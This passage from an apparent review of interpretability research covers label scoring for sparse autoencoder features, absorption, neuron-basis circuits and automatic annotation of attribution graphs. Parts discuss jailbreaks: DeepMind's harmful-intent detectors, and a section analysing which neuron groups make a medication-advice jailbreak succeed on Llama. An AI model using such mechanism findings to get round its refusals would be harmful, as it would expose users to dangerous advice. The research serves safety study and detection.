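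*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) analysed stored scoring data for 500 features and found a rule that gave the right answer 96.9 percent of the time without using the label. Language models that read the labels were right 83.8 percent of the time. Both figures give equal weight to positive and negative examples. The tests' design evidently gives away many of the answers, so a high score is weak evidence that the label is good. The paper does not show that rankings of features based on these scores are wrong. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the labelling and scoring process account for most of the variation in scores, which makes it risky to compare scores from different studies.

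The usual scores also test each label in isolation. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one label can fit many features, and *DECODE* (2026) gives the example of two features that fire on arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. A label about mathematics would score well for both, but a reader could not use it to tell them apart.

A better judge might solve part of the problem. In a user study for *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human judges 97.3 percent of the time on whether a feature would fire. But a language model wrote the labels there, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-5-mini would apply the qualifications in an expert's label. Parkhamchuk and Payne used one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the machine labels and to judge all the labels. Labels in its own style may be easiest for it to apply.

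The second reading explains the size of the gap better, but that doesn't mean the experts' labels were more accurate. Parkhamchuk and Payne say they were, judging by criteria the experts had set out to meet. The sample is also only 27 features from one layer of one small model. That is enough to show that a careful label can score badly, but not whether experts or automatic methods label features better.

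A fairer test would give both kinds of label to people who have never seen the feature and ask them to predict when it fires. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) did this for machine labels only, using features from a medical search system. Five medical experts read each label and judged whether the feature would fire on a passage. Their combined answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. This is some evidence that people outside interpretability can use such labels, but the features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, and the study had no expert-written labels for comparison.

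### Whether more capable agents would help

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (ICLR 2026) suggests that some features seem impossible to explain only because the labeller gets a single attempt. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) tested an agent that could revise its first label up to four times. They ranked each feature's labels using seven automatic measures. A revised label ranked first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

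These figures are less impressive than they look. With one original label and four revisions, a revision would rank first 80 percent of the time by chance if all five were equally good. The individual examples are better evidence. One original label described a feature as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and the revised label added that the text was in informal French.

### Features best described by their effects

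About 15 percent of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined are output features, like the "say Austin" features in the Dallas graph. They report that every automatic method they tried gave wrong labels for these features. Paulo and colleagues describe one such feature in a larger Gemma model, which promotes words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its input.

A feature can also need both an input label and an output label. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. A reader who saw only one label would expect a feature about finance or about armed conflict, depending on which one it was. Together, the labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

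Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels describe a feature's effect on the model's output. They raised the feature's activation while the model continued neutral openings such as "I think", did the same with two random features, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set about 49 percent of the time with labels based on text that activates the feature, about 56 percent with labels based on the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, and about 66 percent with the best combinations of methods.

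Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output labels of 100 features by hand. The two labels were similar for only 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and for another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. All these labels had passed both tests, so a label can be right about a feature's input or output and still leave out most of what matters about the other.

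Output labels can be written even for features with no known activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never fired on the available data and wrote prompts based on the tokens those features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62 percent of the residual-stream features and 9 percent of the MLP-layer features.

Paulo and colleagues argue that output labels will matter more as models improve. An input label has to summarise all the computation that leads up to a feature, which may become too complicated to put into words, while the feature's effect on the output might still be simple. Newer tools, such as the agent in *From Input to Output* (2026), describe both the input and output sides of a feature and then propose how they are connected.

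### Testing features without written labels

A low score can mean that the label is bad, that the scorer misapplied it, or that the feature has no clear pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid the first two possibilities by leaving out the label. In their test, intruder detection, a person or a language model sees five snippets with some tokens marked. Four make the feature fire, and the task is to find the one that does not. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

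Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 105 features from a small language model, and averaged 64 percent. On the snippets with the strongest activations they reached 78 percent. About a third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and they generally found features easier than it did. This suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see. But the only people who took the test were the two researchers who invented it, so their scores are weak evidence about how untrained readers would do.

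Delphi's fuzzing scores were closer to human judgement than its detection scores. Across the 105 features, fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with human accuracy on the intruder test, compared with 0.48 for detection scores. In the 27-feature comparison, the experts' labels did worst on detection, but scoring on fuzzing alone would still have left them 20 points behind Delphi's.

Intruder detection could help explain the 27-feature results. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the best label score for each feature averaged 91.6 percent for features that fire mostly on one token, but 76.7 percent for features spread over many tokens. They take this as weak evidence that faults in the features limit the scores. If people could easily find the intruder for a widely spread feature, the problem would more likely be the label or the scorer than the feature.

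The test doesn't show what a feature means. A person can find the odd snippet without being able to say what the others share, and an overseer who has to act on a feature needs that description. The test also covers only the text that activates a feature, not the feature's effect on the model's output, so a feature like the one for reputation would seem meaningless. It also doesn't show whether a feature fires every time its apparent concept comes up. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that many interpretable features stay off on new text that closely resembles their examples, so even a correct label doesn't mean that a feature reliably detects its concept.

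### Labels from a feature's direction alone

The methods so far depend on collecting text or watching the model's output. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction alone. They give the model a fixed prompt asking for an explanation and add the direction to its activations partway through:

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \bar{n} \, \hat{v}$$

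Here $h$ is the original activation at a token, $\hat{v}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one, $\bar{n}$ is the average size of the activations at the chosen tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and is normally 0.2. The later layers of the model then turn the altered activations into a label. Meng and colleagues trained those layers on feature labels from Neuronpedia, after a language model filtered out the poor ones.

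They measured how often new labels agreed with the Neuronpedia labels for features not in the training data, with another language model as the judge. The best version used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

| Labels used in training | Features with acceptable labels | Features with the best labels | Low-numbered features with the best labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
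| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

This autoencoder's training prioritizes low-numbered features, which may be why they are easier to describe. Agreement was lower for later layers and smaller models. The trained model also worked on a second dictionary for the same layer without further training. It can therefore label a new dictionary with very little compute, since it doesn't need to search for activating text.

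Agreement with Neuronpedia is an imperfect measure of whether a label is right. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about lasting and eternal states, while the new label was just "forever". In the strongest examples, the feature always fires on the word "forever", so the new label was arguably better. But the model learned from labels based on activating text, so it may have learned their mistakes. A feature's direction contains information about what the feature promotes, yet the training rewards the model for describing the text where the feature fires. The test also left out features whose existing labels failed the filter, and those features most need a better method. Meng and colleagues advise against treating the labels as verified without an independent check.

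## Whether neurons are easier to read than learned features

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspected that flaws in the features themselves lower label scores. If so, experts spend part of their effort compensating for an autoencoder's poorly formed features, and better units would take less skill to read. In 2026, several researchers argued that a language model's neurons are already better units.

### Splitting and absorption

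A concept that has one feature in a small dictionary often has several in a larger one. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Each could have an accurate one-sentence label, but neither label would cover the whole concept "starts with L". Someone who found and monitored only the lowercase feature would miss the tokens that start with a capital "L", and vice versa. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this splitting a serious problem, because both features are easy to find.

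Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps that the reader can't see. Another feature in these autoencoders seems to mean "starts with S" and fires on most such tokens, but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word fires instead. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the part of the feature's direction that represents "starts with S", switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature had been supplying the first-letter information that the general feature supplies for most other S words.

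The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "short" has strength 1 in both. Using two features to represent the word incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing in the combined direction needs strength √2 to rebuild the same activation, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the general "starts with S" feature stays off. Chanin and colleagues saw the same effect in a toy autoencoder with four known features. It recovered all four when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one fired only if another did. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not seem to be enough to prevent it.

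An accurate label for the S feature would have to list its exceptions. A labeller that works from text where the feature fires won't encounter them, and a test on random text would rarely include them. A deception feature could likewise have a convincing label and still fail to fire on some forms of deception.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still have such faults. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them captured about 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder, but given this result, the 65 percent of variation that Templeton and colleagues reported capturing in Claude 3 Sonnet is weak evidence that their features are the ones the model uses.

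### Google DeepMind's negative results

Imperfect features could still be good enough for practical work. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data.

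The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples. On the new prompts, it had a better than 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Detectors based on a single autoencoder feature did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. Detectors that combined about 20 features fitted the training prompts but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

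Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. These scored less than 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower for the new ones. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information about harmful intent, so no one could have recovered it by reading the features.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran similar comparisons on a wide range of datasets and found that autoencoder features rarely beat simpler methods. After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

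Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the harmful-intent test is weak evidence of how well autoencoders divide up a model's activations, because even a perfect set of features might not beat a probe trained on labelled examples of what it has to detect. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score would have been fine, but that a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. Marks seems right about the probe's advantage, but that advantage doesn't explain the information lost in reconstruction, which is a fault of the autoencoder.

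The features did help Smith and colleagues find a shortcut in their data. One feature responded to question marks, and it separated harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless dataset contained questions. A probe would probably have learned the same shortcut without anyone noticing, although Kantamneni and colleagues could find such shortcuts with simpler tools too. Someone had to read the feature to find the shortcut. A probe doesn't require this reading, but it can detect only what its examples define.

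Smith and colleagues also point out that average label scores can make a dictionary look more readable than it is. Suppose that 9,900 features have good labels and each fires on one token in 10,000, while 100 features make no sense and each fires on one token in ten. Then 99 percent of the features are readable, but an average token activates about one readable feature and ten unreadable ones.

### Circuits made of neurons

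If the dictionary is the problem, one solution is to do without it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether this makes circuits much larger, as most researchers had assumed. They used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where Llama 3.1 8B has to choose between "have" and "has". They ranked the neurons by influence, kept the top ones, and held all the others at their average values. They scored the resulting circuit $C$ by its faithfulness:

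$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average preference for the correct verb, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate part held at its average value. If $m$ is 4 logits for the whole model, 3.6 for the circuit and 0 for the averaged model, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. A second test holds the circuit's parts at their averages and leaves the rest of the model running, which should bring the score close to 0.

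About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and a circuit of autoencoder features needs about the same number of parts. Earlier comparisons had used an MLP's outputs, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating influence, which freezes the nonlinear steps much as the local replacement model does, removed the remaining difference in size between neuron circuits and feature circuits.

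Another advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model itself, so the graph needs no error nodes for what a dictionary missed. But the experiment counts the parts of a circuit without testing whether anyone can understand them, and its test sentences follow four simple templates. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

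### Do most neurons have one job?

Nick Cammarata makes the strongest claim for the readability of neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata co-wrote the 2023 OpenAI study of GPT-2 XL, which found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent are interpretable, another 7 percent or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer model designs.

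These percentages are shares of poles rather than neurons. A neuron in a model like this can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign counts as a separate pole. A neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative would count as two clean poles.

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for most apparently mixed neurons, and that a neuron instead grows offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay's most striking evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after Cammarata retrained it with modern design improvements, keeping the size and data the same. This is good evidence that a model's design affects how readable its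 neurons are, though an image model may not be a reliable guide to language models.

The 90 percent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before the reader ignores it, and on what counts as one job. Someone who hadn't watched the "do it yourself" neuron develop might reasonably say it has two jobs. The estimate therefore relied on some of the expertise that readers would supposedly no longer need.

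A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Tigges and colleagues traced what makes each neuron fire and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some had several unrelated roles.

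AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison passages were random text, an easy test that Delphi normally uses. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage, but only for strong activations.

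### Replies to the Goodfire work

Other researchers still treat mixed neurons as the normal case. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe them as widespread and a fundamental problem for explaining neurons, and use several cooperating agents to deal with it.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that how readable neurons look depends on the text researchers choose to study. This matters because one purpose of interpretability is to explain behaviour in situations that nobody anticipated. The post also notes that no one outside the leading labs knows whether the results apply to their unpublished designs.

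Tigges and colleagues reported that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations raised their model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. The most detailed reply so far, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the increase in loss within 2.9 percent. Larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total.

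| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

By comparison, only about 235 features in the Haiku transcoder are active on an average token. The comparison favors the transcoder, because it leaves out much of what the model does while these neuron counts leave out very little. Still, a reader trying to account for everything a large model does on one token would have far too many neurons to read, even if each had a perfect label.

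The reply also suggests that a router can make expert neurons look cleaner than they are. If the router sends only certain kinds of token to an expert, the neurons there have few chances to fire on anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as the router did, but inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The reply also does not test the 90 percent estimate, although a labelling study is planned.

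### Reading what a neuron adds

Some of the disagreement comes from judging neurons by the text that makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a November post from Anthropic, instead examines what each neuron contributes to the output. A firing neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron contributes "John" to both. Its automatic label, based on the text where it fires, doesn't mention the name.

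Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This figure counts occasions rather than neurons, so a neuron could still fire for unrelated reasons at different times. It therefore measures something different from what Cammarata claims, though it seems to support that claim. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts are harder to read, because making the model get one wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

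A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind got a similar result for autoencoder features, so using neurons instead of features doesn't remove the advantage of training on examples. Neurons do have the advantage of needing neither labelled examples nor a dictionary.

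### What would change for the reader

Neurons could be easier to label than learned features, and the labels would describe the model itself instead of an approximation of it. The labels would still have to cover what a neuron does as well as where it fires. Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in a version of Llama 3.1 8B and found a neuron whose automatic label was about the word "is" in sentences on state capitals. Changing that one neuron's strength could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions, an effect that can't be inferred from the label.

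The rest of the work is much the same as with features. The tracing program found 257 neurons for the Dallas question, and Arora and colleagues picked out 23 by hand and arranged them in six groups. The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, which is encouraging because that study used a different model, and features instead of neurons. But the "say Austin" group includes a neuron labelled as responding to words ending in "un", and the "Dallas" group includes one that is mainly about Houston, so someone has to work out why they belong there. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* also applied its grouping program to neurons, and grouping was still a separate step.

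Readers still have to check explanations built from neurons. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, but steering the "state" group did not, so the reader has to decide whether that group belongs in the explanation. Like feature graphs, neuron graphs don't explain attention patterns.

Neurons may be easier to label than features, but the studies so far use different models and different standards for readability. Researchers could test this more directly by following Dunefsky and colleagues' blind comparison. They would mix neurons and features from the same model, hide which is which, and ask people outside the field to predict when each one fires and how it affects the output.

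## Automatic descriptions of whole graphs

Even with a perfect label for every neuron or feature, a reader would still have to sort hundreds of labels into groups. Arora and colleagues did this by hand for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. In 2026, several teams wrote programs to do the grouping and describe the groups. The programs cost little to run and often recover what experts found. But their output is harder to judge than a single label, because a group can be coherent and well described without explaining how the model reached its answer.

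### How ADAG groups and labels neurons

*ADAG* (April 2026), by the same four researchers, takes a set of related prompts and produces a labelled graph for each. It first scores every neuron by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the logits of the five most likely answers change with that activation. It then discards neurons that account for less than 0.5 percent of the total.

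The program then computes two profiles for each remaining neuron. The input attribution $a$ measures how much of the neuron's activation came from each token of the prompt, and the output contribution $c$ measures how much the neuron added to each candidate answer:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad c_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the input vector of token $i$, and $y_j$ is the logit of candidate answer $j$. Human readers usually look at the text just before a neuron fires and the tokens it promotes at that point, so they miss influences from further away. In a sample of 128 neurons from each layer of Llama, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers.

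Next, the program compares the profiles of each pair of neurons. Suppose two neurons have these values for the Dallas question:

| | From "capital" | From "Dallas" | To "Austin" | To "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The similarity of two profiles is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the inputs it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and for the outputs it is (5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. The program combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. Here it is 2 × 0.96 × 0.6 / (0.96 + 0.6) = 0.74.

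If neuron B suppressed both answers instead, its output values would be −3 and −4 and the output similarity would be −0.6. The program replaces negative similarities with zero, so the harmonic mean would be zero. With an ordinary average, the result would be 0.18, and the two neurons might still end up in one group. Switching that group off would then remove both a push towards "Austin" and a push away from it, and the effects could cancel.

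With $p_n$ and $q_n$ as the input and output similarities on prompt $n$, the overall similarity of two neurons is the average over the $N$ prompts where both survive pruning:

$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{2\,p_n q_n}{p_n + q_n}$$

Spectral clustering, a standard method, treats these similarities as links in a network and splits the network into groups by cutting mostly weak links. A person chooses the number of groups.

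Nobody had defined a good group, so the researchers chose three criteria to measure: members should behave alike, group sizes should be fairly even, and members should not have opposite effects. With 64 groups, fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs within a group had wholly opposite effects, compared with 10.3 percent for k-means, a common alternative. Group sizes were also far more even than with k-means. But this only shows that the harmonic mean works as designed. The method scored just 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly the groups separate, so many neurons could plausibly have gone into a different group.

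To label a group, the program averages its members' profiles, and a language model writes several candidate descriptions of the inputs and outputs. As with single neurons, a simulator scores each description, and the program keeps the best ones. Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the input and output descriptions into a label of one to three words.

### Comparison with an expert on the Dallas graph

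The researchers tested the descriptions on eight groups that people had already made for the Dallas question. An expert and the program each described the groups from the same evidence, and a model scored both sets of descriptions.

| Group | Input score, expert | Input score, program | Output score, expert | Output score, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
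| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Average of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The program seems to match the expert on inputs and do much better on outputs. However, each of its scores is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same measure that the table reports. The researchers found that going from 5 attempts to 20 substantially raised the scores for input descriptions, so with a single attempt the program would probably have scored below the expert on those.

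The output gap is larger, but Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote those descriptions and made the predictions that scored them, so its own style may have had an advantage, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison. The test also involved only one expert and one graph, and because people had made the groups, it did not evaluate the program's grouping.

### What happens when a group is switched off

Steering tests the groups and labels together. On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Switching off the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4 percent. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. These effects fit the labels and the two-step explanation that experts had found by hand.

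The other 23 groups tested on this question had little effect. They include "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids", which are in the graph because the program formed its groups from questions about all the states. An expert would ignore them, but a newcomer might wonder why a graph for a question about Dallas includes Hawaii.

In a second model, Qwen3 32B, switching off a group labeled "Sacramento S-capitals" on the Dallas question cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100 percent to 1 percent. Going by the labels, a newcomer would be most likely to ignore this group. *ADAG* describes it in the text as a broad group for capitals, which fits the result better than the label does.

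The same group can also get different labels. Group 36 in the Llama results is "Los Angeles California" in one table and "state tokens" in another. The longer descriptions behind the labels are often garbled. The one for the "Dallas Texas" group lists "hard drinks" and "Virginia Beach" among the words that activate the group.

Addition was harder to test. The researchers traced all 10,000 sums of two two-digit numbers, which took about six hours on four GPUs, and sorted the neurons into 256 groups. For 18 + 24, some labels seem informative, such as "sums near 42", although that group is also active for sums around 140. Switching off or doubling any single group did not change the answer. The model may add numbers through many weak contributions. If so, steering one group at a time cannot confirm or refute its label.

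### Groups that changed the rate of harmful advice

The researchers also used the program to study a jailbreak that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about medication. An earlier automated search had produced the prompt and about 150 rewordings, with success rates from 0 to 88.5 percent. The program sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers then switched off or doubled each group on the original prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 50 replies for each setting. When no group was changed, 28 percent of replies were harmful.

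| Label | Harmful replies with group off | Harmful replies with group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |
| safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |

The evidence is strongest for the first two groups. Switching each group off had the opposite effect from doubling it, and each group's influence correlated with the success rate across the rewordings (−0.70 and 0.71). These findings help explain why the jailbreak works, and nobody had to read individual neurons to get them.

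The evidence is weaker for most other groups. For ten of the 20, both switching the group off and doubling it raised the rate of harmful advice, though some of the increases were within the margin of error. Llama's caution on this prompt seems easy to disturb, so a rise in harmful advice doesn't show that a group was responsible for safety.

### Would the labels help a layperson?

Strengthening the "safety refusal trigger" more than doubled the rate of harmful advice, and removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it. Both changes would seem sensible to an official who had only the labels and wanted to make the model safer. The label "medication safety deflection" could mean deflecting the user towards safety or deflecting safety concerns, and only the steering result suggests which reading is closer.

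The label "ridiculous-to-introductory" is nearly useless to someone who doesn't know how the program writes labels, though it isn't misleading in the same way. The group it describes responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt and, judging by the second half of the label, promotes the opening words of a reply. The label doesn't mention medicine or danger. Part of the problem is that the summarising model's instructions limited it to three words and banned vague ones such as "answer" and "response".

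A layperson would learn more from a sentence such as "Responds to the word 'ridiculous'; doubling it raised harmful medical advice from 28 to 90 percent." Writing that sentence requires a steering test, which the program doesn't use when it writes labels. Someone must also have decided to measure harmful medical advice.

### Grouping features by their written labels

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu tried a simpler method. GPT-5 mini labels each transcoder feature from five example texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups from the labels of the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups.

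The method uses the graph to select features but ignores its arrows and each feature's layer and position in the prompt. It relies instead on long written instructions for GPT-5 mini to leave out most grammar and punctuation features, separate features for a concept from features that promote the word for it, and use everyday names of at most five words. These names should be much easier for a layperson to read than ADAG's.

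The automatic method costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585, while a researcher needs one to two hours to do the same work by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B. A model wrote a description of each group and used it in two tests. In the first, it had to find the one feature label out of ten that belonged to the group. In the second, it had to pick the five text samples out of ten that activated the group's features.

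| Groups made by | Features grouped per graph | Correct feature label | Correct text samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Program, top 100 features | 49 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Program, all features | 208 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The program's lead on the first test is not very meaningful, because the program formed its groups by comparing written labels and the test involves a model matching written labels. People may also group features that play the same role in a graph even if their labels differ. On the second test, which uses the actual text, the program and the people did about equally well.

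The 93.4 percent is also inflated, probably because the wrong options were too easy to rule out. The program scored between 81 and 83 percent when it grouped the top 50, 100, 150 or 200 features, and reached 93.4 percent only when it sorted all of them. The wrong options come from ungrouped features, and after the program has sorted everything, the features left ungrouped are mostly those it classed as irrelevant.

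A second experiment tested whether the program would find the middle step in 100 questions about capitals. The middle step was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half. The program found a group for the right state or country in 97 questions. Of the other three, it missed features that were present in two, and the pruned graph had no such features in one. Steering confirmed that the groups affected the answers, since suppressing them made the correct answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely.

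GPT-5 mini receives the prompt and the model's likely answers, so it could have guessed "Texas" without the features. The instructions limit it to names from the feature labels, and the steering results suggest that the groups contained the right features. A stronger check would be to give it the features from a different question and see whether it still reported "Texas".

### Coherent groups that explain nothing

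The same method failed on addition. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. When Patel, Zhang and Hu ran their program on about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of its 1,885 group names described an arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to a digit or symbol in the question, and many of the rest referred to producing a number.

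Despite this, the groups scored 87 percent on the feature-label test and 70 percent on the text test. A group called "plus sign" can be accurate and easy to recognise without explaining how the model adds. High scores therefore show that a group's members belong together, but explaining how the model works requires other evidence.

ADAG's labels for addition were more specific, probably because ADAG compared how neurons behaved across 10,000 sums. Example texts from the internet rarely show that a feature responds to a particular range of totals. Which method works better may depend on whether the behaviour comes from recalling facts or calculating.

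Patel, Zhang and Hu also ran their program on the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, a small test of whether neurons are easier to read than transcoder features. The program put 60 percent of the features into groups but only 22 percent of the neurons. For one question about Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the features but not among the neurons. These results are evidence against neurons being easier to read in this model, at least for a method that relies mainly on the text where a neuron fires.

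### Searching 1,000 graphs for something interesting

Automatic annotation lets researchers look for unexpected behaviour across many prompts instead of studying one chosen prompt. Patel, Zhang and Hu annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages. GPT-5.4 rated each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, such as hidden intermediate steps and competing answers. The researchers reviewed the ten graphs selected by this process and found two of them interesting.

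In the first graph, Gemma completed a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph had several groups of features about rivers, although the sentence never mentioned water. The researchers suggest that Gemma had planned ahead, because it continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". The features could also reflect a simple association, since "North Fork" is a common name for part of a river. In the second graph, about an Academy Award, separate groups represented several award categories that the model might have named next.

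Annotating the 1,000 graphs at $0.05 each would cost about $50, whereas doing it by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. That is a gain even if only two graphs were worth reading. But the researchers didn't report how many interesting graphs the filter rejected, so its miss rate is unknown. The examples in the rating instructions also came from Lindsey and colleagues' findings, which favours mechanisms experts already know about. A search for dangerous behaviour would need different criteria, and a high miss rate would matter much more.

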